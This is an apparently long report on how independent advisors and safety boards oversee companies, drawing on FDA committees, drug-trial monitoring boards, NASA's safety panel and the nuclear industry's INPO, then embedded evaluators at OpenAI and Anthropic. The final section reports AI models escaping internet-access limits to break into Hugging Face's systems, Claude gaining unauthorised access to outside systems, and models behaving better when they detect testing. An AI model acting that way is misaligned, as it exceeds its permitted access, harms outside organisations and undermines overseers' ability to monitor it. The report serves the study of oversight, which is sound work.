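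The first two results are striking. If funding were unrelated to opinion, eleven groups would split perfectly along funding lines only about once in 460 times. Yet the same funded and unfunded groups hardly differed on whether companies should be able to advertise on television and radio. The breast-screening result came from only 16 groups and was not statistically significant. The Medicare figure of 75 per cent is about what one would expect if funding made no difference, because so many American patient groups take industry money.

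Fabbri and colleagues rated the evidence on groups' positions as very low quality. All 26 studies looked at a single point in time, so none could show that a group changed its position after receiving money. A company may prefer to fund groups that already agree with it. This can still distort public debate, because friendly groups then have money for staff and travel that their critics lack, but it would not mean the company had captured them. The same selection problem makes long-serving auditors hard to judge.

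The influence may also reach regulators indirectly. FDA committees that review drugs usually include one patient representative and one consumer representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy organisation that drug companies funded. At 11 per cent, the funders included the company whose drug was under review, and often nobody mentioned the connection at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure form covers such ties under the heading "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 per cent of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether representatives with these ties voted differently.

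### How expert advisors with exclusive ties voted

Better evidence on votes comes from the FDA's expert advisors, though they are mostly doctors and scientists, not patient groups, and their financial ties to companies are personal. Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of the FDA's drug committees at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members had to declare their financial interests, so she could compare members tied only to the company seeking approval, members tied to both that company and its competitors, and members with no ties.

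Committee members with a tie to the company alone were more likely to vote for it than members with no ties. Their odds of doing so, meaning the chance of a vote for the company divided by the chance of a vote against, were 1.49 times as high. For people who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were almost five times those of members with no ties, the largest difference found. Members who also had ties to competitors did not differ detectably from members with none. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) converted these results into probabilities. Committee members overall had a 52 per cent chance of voting for the company, those with a tie to it alone had a 63 per cent chance, and those who advised only that company had an 84 per cent chance.

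One possible reason is that an expert with several clients depends less on any one of them. For the evaluator in the earlier example, this would mean that less future income is at stake in any one report. An expert who works with competing companies also hears each company criticize its rivals' products. But companies did not choose their advisors at random. A scientist who believes in a drug is more likely both to join its maker's board and to vote for it, and a scientist whom every company wants to hire may already be unusually independent. Pham-Kanter adjusted for other differences between members and meetings but could not rule out these explanations. She also did not measure how long the ties had lasted.

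The type of payment also seemed to matter. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a summary of the research, links favourable votes to exclusive ties with the company, including shares and paid speaking. Members who took fees from both the company and its competitors were less likely to support the company than members with no ties. A rule that treats all ties as equally harmful may therefore exclude some of the stricter experts, though it would be odd to conclude that regulators should look for advisors with more clients.

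Other researchers have argued that these conflicts hardly matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported on a study of 221 meetings, which found that excluding the votes of members with financial ties would not have changed any final result. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, covered a later analysis with a similar conclusion. Both findings can be consistent with Pham-Kanter's, because only about 13 per cent of members at a typical meeting had a conflict. Raising one member's chance of voting yes from 52 to 63 per cent adds an average of about a tenth of a vote, which would rarely change the outcome.

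The effect could be much larger on a council where everyone has the same tie. All the members of an AI company's own council advise that company, and their ties are all exclusive unless some also advise its rivals. If twelve members each had a 52 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, about six would be expected to vote for it, compared with about ten at 84 per cent. This is only an illustration, since drug votes may be a poor guide to votes on chatbots, and OpenAI's council unanimously opposed erotic chat. But it suggests that a council could reduce the risk by recruiting some members who also advise competitors, much as the patient-run boards do.

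### Aducanumab: the regulator overruled its advisors

In 2019, the American company Biogen stopped its two main trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because they seemed certain to fail. In a fuller analysis, Biogen then found a small benefit at the highest dose in one trial but not the other. In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee on nervous-system drugs whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain, and none said yes.

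The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, reasoning that aducanumab removed a protein called amyloid from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. The agency had told the committee in November that it was not relying on amyloid in this way, so the members never had a chance to advise on the argument used to approve the drug. Three of them resigned within days of the approval. One, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called the decision probably the worst drug approval in recent American history.

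Another of the three, the neurologist David Knopman, had worked on one of Biogen's trials. The FDA kept him out of the November meeting because of that tie, yet he was among the drug's best-known critics. On average, members with exclusive ties vote favourably more often, but such ties are a poor guide to what any one person thinks. The committee's consumer representatives also had unusually many indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz found that at 89 per cent of its meetings over the decade, the consumer representative was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. Those ties produced no votes for Biogen on the main question.

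The Alzheimer's Association, the largest American charity for the disease, campaigned for approval. It received money from Biogen and its partner Eisai, although drug companies supplied only a small share of its income. Public Citizen, a consumer group that takes no corporate money, campaigned against approval. This looks like the pattern in the studies of patient groups, but the Association had other reasons to want the drug. No new Alzheimer's medicine had appeared since 2003, and many of its members could not wait much longer for one.

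The advisors had little direct power, since the FDA does not have to follow its committees' advice. But the resignations added to a public outcry, and in July the agency narrowed its recommendation to people in the early stages of the disease and asked for an independent investigation of its dealings with Biogen. Congressional investigators later criticised FDA staff for working unusually closely with the company and failing to keep proper records of their contacts. If long contact led to capture, it was more likely among the agency's staff than among its outside advisors. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials, which had more effect than the vote or the resignations. Biogen gave up on aducanumab in 2024.

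### When patients and companies want the same drug

A patient organisation may support its sponsor's drug simply because its members are ill and the drug might help them. The same could be true of people who speak at the FDA's public hearings. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* described an analysis of 1,481 speeches, nearly half of them by patients and their relatives. According to PharmaVoice, 43 per cent of the speeches came from people who declared a conflict of interest, but over a third of the payments reported were for travel and lodging. Patients who accepted travel money to speak for a drug probably supported it before the company paid.

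This is a good reply where the two interests coincide, as they often do over approval but usually don't over price. ACT UP wanted people to have AZT but attacked Burroughs Wellcome over the drug's price. The Alzheimer's Association welcomed aducanumab, then called Biogen's price of $56,000 a year "simply unacceptable". A captured organisation would more likely have kept quiet, so the criticism counts in the Association's favour, though it came after the approval, which Biogen needed most. Fabbri and colleagues' four studies are small, but they are more worrying than support for a new drug would be, because they all concerned issues on which the sponsors' interests conflicted with those of patients or the public.

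Patients also disagree among themselves about what is good for them. In the saquinavir dispute, Jeff Getty of ACT UP's San Francisco branch told Thomas that he had expected the new drug to fill a space in his medicine cabinet by November. Gregg Gonsalves of TAG wanted to know when people should start and stop taking such drugs. For someone who might die within the year, an unproven drug now may well be worth more than a proven one later, while someone recently infected has more to lose from years on a drug that does not work. Getty's interests happened to match Roche's, but he would have wanted the drug whoever made it.

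## What made independent safety boards effective or weak?

Some outsiders watch while a danger is still developing, whereas patient groups and FDA committees usually work from results that a company has already finished collecting. A data monitoring committee sees a drug trial's results before the company does, NASA's safety panel questions engineers preparing a launch, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams into working reactors. NASA's panel and INPO have dealt with the same organisations for decades, and a monitoring committee may follow one company's trial for years. None of the three can order anyone to stop, and their warnings have had very different results.

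### How a data monitoring committee works

An outside advisory group proposed data monitoring committees to the US government's heart institute in 1967, arguing that people who had designed a trial could not be fully objective about early signs of trouble. Drug companies began using the committees widely in the 1990s. US regulations require one only for emergency trials in which researchers cannot get every patient's consent. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness. That guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026).

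CTTI, a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, recommends that the company and the committee agree on a written charter before the first patient joins. The charter covers who sits on the committee, when it meets, which analyses it will see and what it may recommend. Agreeing on these rules early makes it harder to change them later to suit the results.

Company staff can attend the open session of each meeting and discuss practical matters, such as how many patients have dropped out. In the closed session, only the members and the statistician who prepared the figures see how patients on the drug are doing compared with the others. The company normally doesn't learn these results until the trial ends, because managers who knew their drug was doing worse might alter the trial. This confidentiality keeps information from the company, whereas the agreements that advisors to technology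 companies sign usually keep it from the public.

The committee also needs rules for deciding when a difference is large enough to act on. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5 per cent level will wrongly find a difference one time in 20. If the committee tests five times as results accumulate, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. A rule that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977 brings that chance back to 5 per cent. At each of the five tests, the committee counts a difference as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than about 1.6 per cent of the time. Committees usually accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and they treat the rules as guidelines, since an unexpected side effect may complicate a good result.

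The company, or a steering committee that runs the trial, generally picks the safety committee's members, and the company usually pays them. The FDA advises that members have no other continuing financial ties to the company or its direct competitors. This advice is stricter about competitors than the evidence on drug advisory votes suggests it needs to be. The company also decides whether to follow the committee's recommendations. But if the committee finds an unexpected serious harm that the drug may well have caused, the company must report it to the FDA. The FDA can also ask for the committee's minutes after the trial, so a company would have trouble hiding that it had overruled its committee.

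Long relationships between companies and experts make independent board members hard to find. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes four companies that wanted a shared committee for safety studies of hormone-related drugs. All four had worked for years with many of the leading experts. The companies paid the members through a contractor, and later concluded that the contractor or a professional body could also have found the candidates.

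Some people have proposed that a public body choose every committee's members. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, doubted that one organisation could find the right experts for so many trials. She suggested instead that the FDA or a central ethics committee could reject candidates with conflicts of interest, though the FDA would need more staff to do it.

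Public funders can also pressure their own committees. Ellenberg described how staff of the government's heart institute sat in on every committee discussion of the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large trials that included hormone treatment. The staff refused to let the committee meet without them and sometimes pressed it about what to recommend. Many committee members depend on government grants, so they have a reason to give way. The institute later allowed private sessions. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) went further and excluded staff with any scientific involvement in a trial from monitoring its interim results.

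### The Vioxx committee

In 1999 the American company Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Its VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with one of those drugs, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) examines how the results were presented in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, but 0.4 per cent of patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent on naproxen. The journal article reported the heart attack result as a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen, which made a nearly fivefold difference look like a benefit of naproxen.

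The trial's monitoring committee saw signs of the problem before the public did. In late 1999, according to documents from later lawsuits, its members learned that 79 of about 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart trouble, compared with 41 on naproxen. If the drugs had been equally safe, chance would have produced a split that uneven less than once in 1,000 trials. The committee let the trial continue and asked Merck to plan a proper analysis of the heart data.

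There was a case for continuing the trial. Merck had designed it to study effects on the stomach, and because no one took a placebo, the committee could not tell whether Vioxx was harming hearts or naproxen was protecting them. The published article favoured the second explanation. An FDA reviewer said that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported it, and that naproxen looked like the better choice for the heart whatever the reason. For the patients in the trial, which drug was safer for the heart mattered more than why, although the committee also had to consider that Vioxx was preventing dangerous bleeding.

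National Public Radio reported in 2006 that the committee's chair and his wife had owned about $73,000 of Merck shares, and that Merck had given him a consulting contract around the time the trial ended. Ellenberg thought the discovery had surely led many people to believe, "fairly or unfairly", that these ties made him judge the safety data less strictly. Nobody can prove whether they did, and he was only one member of the committee, but Merck could easily have avoided the doubt by choosing someone else.

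It is also unclear how much the committee controlled. The published article left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients because they happened after a cut-off date. Co-author Thomas Schnitzer told Pharm Exec that the committee had set the date. The journal's editors said Merck had chosen it shortly before the trial ended, and that it was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems.

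Another group of Vioxx trials, in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory problems, shows what can happen without a committee. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) found that Merck had analyses showing about three times the risk of death on Vioxx as on placebo, but did not promptly give them to the FDA or publish them. The figures Merck submitted in July 2001, 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, came from a method that made the difference look smaller. When the FDA raised questions that December, Merck disclosed that one of the trials, protocol 078, had no monitoring committee. A committee would at least have shown the death figures to people outside the company.

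Another Merck trial had an effective safety board. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in people who had had bowel polyps, and in September 2004 the board recommended stopping it because Vioxx patients had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide within weeks, giving up more than $2.5 billion a year in sales. Merck sponsored both trials, so a company's role in setting up a safety board can't by itself explain why one board acted and the other waited. The placebo group probably explains much of the difference, because the extra heart attacks could not be attributed to naproxen protecting the patients in the comparison group.

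Merck's board then paid for an inquiry into the company's conduct. The Los Angeles Times article *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* reported that the inquiry took 20 months, cost about $21 million, and criticised some of Merck's marketing but largely cleared top management. That conclusion may be right, but Merck had again paid for the judgement on its own behaviour. Berman, who had the company's internal emails, was much harsher, arguing that Merck had known of the risk while it was promoting the drug.

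### The board that objected to AstraZeneca's results

The NIH appointed the safety board for AstraZeneca's American trial of its Covid-19 vaccine. On Friday 19 March 2021 the board let the company analyse 141 confirmed cases dating from before 17 February. It also told the company to make sure that newer, unconfirmed cases would not change the result much, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. The company looked at them and thought the effect would be negligible. On Monday 22 March, AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021) reported that the vaccine was 79 per cent effective against symptomatic illness, but did not mention that the figure might change.

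The board had met AstraZeneca several times over the previous two months and had seen estimates of 69 to 74 per cent, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by National Geographic. Late that Monday it sent the company an angry letter, complaining that AstraZeneca had picked the number "most favorable for the study" over newer and fuller data (Fortune, 2021).

The objection became public because the board wrote to government agencies as well as the company. It notified NIAID and the federal agency that funds emergency medicines, according to Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*. Within hours, NIAID said in a statement that the results might include outdated information and urged AstraZeneca to work with the board on newer results. The letter then leaked to the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Anthony Fauci, still NIAID's director three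 decades after his dispute with AIDS activists, said the institute could not leave such a letter unanswered. According to IFLScience, he worried that people might later accuse NIAID of a cover-up.

AstraZeneca agreed the same day to provide newer data, as CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reported. Its staff reviewed 49 more cases in two days, a job that normally takes weeks. AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021) gave a new efficacy figure of 76 per cent. For people aged 65 and over, the figure was 85 per cent, up from 80. The company had shown these results to the board, and this time it disclosed that 14 possible cases were still awaiting review. The University of Oxford (2021), which had developed the vaccine, described the new data as consistent with the old.

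A change of three percentage points seems hardly worth the fuss, but the newer cases were less flattering than that suggests. Two people in the trial received the vaccine for every one who received a placebo. With 141 cases, 79 per cent efficacy implies about 42 cases among the vaccinated and 99 among the rest. With 190 cases, 76 per cent implies about 62 and 128. The extra 49 cases therefore split roughly 20 to 29, which on their own would give an efficacy of

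1 − (20 ÷ 2)/29 ≈ 0.66, or 66 per cent.

This is a rough estimate from rounded figures and few cases, but it helps to explain the board's concern. The full results, published in a journal that September, showed efficacy of 74 per cent, the top of the range the board had seen in the spring.

AstraZeneca's executives complained that nobody had called them before going public. The difference between 79 and 76 per cent was not statistically significant, and the dispute damaged confidence in a vaccine that worked, when several countries had already restricted its use over rare blood clots. A week later, Fauci said he had never questioned the company's data. A private call on the Monday might have produced the same correction with less harm. But the board had already advised the company privately on the Friday, and the company had decided for itself how much the newer cases mattered.

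The AstraZeneca board and the VIGOR committee were appointed by different bodies, but they also faced different decisions. The AstraZeneca board complained about a number that the company could recalculate in two days, and correcting it did not threaten the product. The VIGOR committee would have had to recommend stopping a major trial on evidence that had two possible explanations. So the two cases do not prove that public appointment makes a committee braver, especially given what happened at the heart institute.

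### NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Congress responded that year by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. NASA's administrator appoints up to nine members to six-year terms. The panel reviewed the plans NASA referred to it and advised the administrator on hazards, but it could not delay a launch.

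By 2002 the panel's members were worried about the space shuttle because tight budgets had led NASA to postpone safety improvements and repairs to ageing equipment. That April, Richard Blomberg, the panel's outgoing chair, told a congressional committee that he had "never been as concerned for Space Shuttle safety as now". He added that he was not worried about the next flight, but that nobody would know when the safety margin had become too thin. The following February, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth and all seven astronauts died.

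Just after the accident, the *New York Times* reported that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members and two of its consultants around the time of these warnings. A sixth member resigned in protest. Some of those removed thought NASA wanted to suppress their criticism, while NASA said it had wanted younger members with newer skills. Either explanation is possible, and the episode shows how a rule that sounds like a precaution against capture can also remove critics. Terms with end dates set in advance would have left less room for suspicion.

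Blomberg's testimony warned about budgets and ageing equipment, so it predicted the Columbia disaster less closely than it seems to in hindsight. The shuttle was lost because a piece of foam from the fuel tank struck its wing at launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage but never got them. More money for upgrades might not have changed either of these things. A panel that warns about tight budgets every year will also seem right whenever an accident happens, whatever the cause. Blomberg's warning was still reasonable, since the investigators later listed budget and schedule pressure among the background causes.

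The Columbia investigators also criticised the panel for having had little influence on NASA. All nine members resigned in September 2003. Some of the blame was probably unfair, because NASA was free to ignore the panel and had recently replaced most of its members. But a long annual report full of general concerns is also easy for an administrator to acknowledge and then ignore.

NASA gave the panel a new charter that November, under which it reports every quarter. A 2005 law required the panel to send its annual report to Congress as well as to the administrator and, for as long as the shuttle flew, to assess whether NASA was carrying out the Columbia investigators' recommendations. The administrator still appoints the members. The main change was that Congress, which funds NASA, now had a regular, independent account of what NASA had and had not done.

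The panel has since had some clear successes, at different speeds:

- In December 2019 Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the space station on a test flight without a crew. At a public meeting in February 2020, a panel member revealed a second software fault, which could have caused a serious failure as the capsule returned. NASA and Boeing answered reporters' questions about it the next day, and their review team eventually made 80 recommendations. Boeing repeated the flight at its own expense.
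- The panel recommended in its report for 2021 that one manager should have authority over the whole of Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Congress ordered NASA to create such an office in August 2022, and NASA opened it in March 2023.
- For about a decade, the panel pressed NASA to prepare a safe way of bringing down the International Space Station. NASA hired SpaceX to build a vehicle for this in June 2024.

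In each case, others were asking for the same things, so the panel can't claim sole credit. The Starliner case is the best evidence of its influence, because the public learned of the second fault from the panel. The Artemis recommendation is a good example of diagonal accountability.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end public support for nuclear power everywhere. Each company therefore had a strong interest in how the worst of the others ran its plants.

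INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, spend about two weeks at each site and return roughly every two years. They watch people work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice, and discuss the findings with the plant's managers. Visitors who run a reactor are hard to fool, and they also know that the people they inspect may one day inspect them, which might make them helpful or lenient.

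Rees showed that expert advice was not enough on its own. INPO also rated each plant from 1 (best) to 5. At a private annual meeting, its president showed the companies' chief executives all the ratings, with each company named. Executives whose plants had done badly faced this in front of peers whose respect mattered. Some then demanded explanations from managers who had been playing down INPO's reports for years.

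The insurer that the electricity companies jointly owned also required them to belong to INPO and considered its ratings when setting premiums. A company that ignored INPO risked attracting the attention of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could fine it or close its plant. Companies could hardly leave INPO to escape a bad rating, so its reviewers had less reason than most advisors to fear losing access.

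Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company, shows how much these pressures mattered. INPO had criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but the company had done little about it. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut. The company produced a recovery plan, but in January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to its leaders that the company's approach to managing nuclear plants had not really changed. His criticism became public, and within months the company's president resigned and its chief executive announced his retirement. The plant restarted in 1989 under new management.

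INPO had known about the poor management at Peach Bottom for years, but its private warnings failed until the regulator had shut the plant and the company was losing money every day. On one reading, INPO still forced out the leaders of a large company, which no technology ethics board has come close to doing. Rees treated Peach Bottom as a lesson for INPO as well as the company, because it showed that peers too polite to go over a chief executive's head could be ignored. Afterwards, INPO was more willing to take its concerns to a company's board of directors.

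Critics object that INPO keeps its plant reports and ratings secret. People who live near a reactor cannot find out its rating. A project run by the consumer group Public Citizen sued for INPO reports held by the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against the project because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not normally release them. INPO argues that plant staff would admit fewer mistakes if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. That is plausible for interviews and descriptions of errors. It is a weaker argument for hiding the overall rating, though publishing ratings would give companies more reason to dispute each grade with the reviewers.

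INPO's reputation also benefits from the fact that no American reactor has melted down since 1979. But the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, companies closed some of their weaker plants, and serious accidents are rare enough that luck may have played a part. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. If the lining had burst, people would probably now cite INPO as an example of failed industry self-regulation.

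AI developers could copy the ratings meeting fairly easily, but the motive behind it may be harder to reproduce. Electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so a chief executive lost no customers by helping another company. AI developers compete directly, and some might expect to gain from a rival's accident. They would have more reason to police each other if they believed a disaster at one company would bring harsh laws for all of them.

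### How the warnings reached someone who could act

| Warning | Who received it | What gave it force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR committee, 1999 | Merck | Little before the trial ended | Trial continued; Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004 |
| AstraZeneca's board, 2021 | The company and two government agencies | NIAID's public statement and a leak | New figure in two days |
| NASA panel on shuttle budgets, 2002 | NASA and Congress | Nothing specific | Columbia lost the next year |
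| NASA panel on Starliner, 2020 | The public, at an open meeting | Press attention and NASA's role as customer | Wider review and a repeat flight |
| INPO on Peach Bottom, 1980s | The plant's owner, privately | Little until the NRC closed the plant | Leaders left in 1988 |

The warnings that worked fastest immediately reached people outside the organisation. They also concerned specific problems, such as an outdated figure or a software fault, that a company could confirm or deny within days. An outside audience may not be enough on its own. Blomberg warned Congress in person, but he could not say which part of the shuttle would fail or when. The AstraZeneca board and the panel member who spoke about Starliner gave their listeners something definite to ask the company about.

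Long contact seems to have helped the advisors see problems. The AstraZeneca board knew that 79 per cent was too high because it had followed the trial, and INPO understood Peach Bottom's management well before the NRC closed the plant. How the advisors used that knowledge depended more on whether they could safely tell someone else. When a company or agency can replace its advisors, as NASA did, the next group has a reason to be careful.

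Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. Monitoring committees usually recommend continuing a trial, and outsiders rarely hear about early scares that faded as more patients joined. If committees stopped every trial with a worrying early trend, they would also stop some good drugs. Judging the VIGOR committee fairly would require knowing how often other committees saw a similar pattern, let the trial continue and turned out to be right. Nobody appears to have collected those cases, or the warnings from NASA's panel and INPO that were not followed by accidents.

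## How independent are the evaluators now working inside AI companies?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside testers work inside them. These embedded evaluators can see unreleased models, internal records and sometimes the staff who build the models. This gives them a better chance of finding problems than any technology ethics board had. Like the safety boards that oversee drug trials and rockets, they need a safe way to tell someone else what they find. The companies have kept considerable control over this reporting, who comes in and how long they stay.

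### Why testing moved inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly questioned nearly finished models remotely, shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments or carry out cyberattacks.

Tests like these reveal little about how a developer uses its own models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst failures could happen inside a company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

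An incident at OpenAI strengthened this argument. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got round limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research pointed out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attempt to have an outside evaluator work inside an AI company. In March 2026, one employee of the non-profit METR spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. They could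 not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Outside scrutiny can help before the outsiders have looked at anything. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Staff might have noticed the gap eventually, but they noticed it in August because they had to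 give the records to someone else.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage that Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Amodei asked every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic would do so whether or not the others did. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the models and how they were trained. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. He named METR as an example, but Gyges objected that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

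On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. All this was voluntary, and the phrase has no agreed meaning. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as their developers intend. They would also let evaluators see anything else they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing.

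OpenAI set out its own priorities ten days after Altman's promise. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. It also wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and to be able to request redactions. Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

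OpenAI planned to have assessors check its safety claims, which are specific, testable statements about a model. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. Precise claims are easier to check than a general promise to be careful, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends a similar method. But the company writes the claims, so an assessor could confirm every one and still miss a danger that none of them mentions.

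Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that they might not achieve much if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight when making decisions.

### What the companies agreed to

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator under the new commitment. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and safeguards. METR had been working at Anthropic since August, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Over eleven weeks, that is about 28 person-weeks of work, compared with three in March. Anthropic also reached an agreement with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats.

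OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. METR will set its own priorities within the access it gets. The fourth assessor is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

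The table compares the arrangements for which most detail is known. Dashes mark unknown terms, which does not mean that no term exists.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Investment planned over five years | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
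| Payment | Anthropic pays | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | – | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Staff approval | – | – | – | OpenAI must approve everyone |
| Access to employees | Direct conversations planned | About fifteen interviews | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | – |
| Company review and redaction | No standard yet | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions of non-public information |
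| Unreleased models | Access during training planned | – | Access to selected models | Access to at least one, but no published results about internal-only models |
| Disputes | – | – | Under OpenAI's general protocols | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

Goodfire's role is different. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, which they will use to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but it is closer to what an expert council does than to holding a company to account.

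METR is the only one of these evaluators with arrangements at both companies, and it also has ties to others. Four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each approved what non-public information METR could disclose. If Pham-Kanter's findings about drug committees apply here, an evaluator that works with several competitors should be less inclined to favour any one of them. But every AI developer might prefer a mild report on risks that affect the whole industry, and working with more developers would not protect METR from that pressure.

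### Transluce's terms in practice

Transluce described its agreement with OpenAI in unusual detail before starting work. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December. They will examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). They will also see some of OpenAI's alignment tests, many records of earlier training and tests, and documents supporting its safety cases.

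Transluce's team can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Without such a list, a company can steer an assessment undetected by refusing the most useful requests. None of the five technology companies is known to have let its board publish one.

OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable when outsiders will handle trade secrets. But a company could also use it to keep out critics, and the public would have trouble telling when it had done so. A fairly easy safeguard would be for the company to publish the number of people it had turned down, without naming them.

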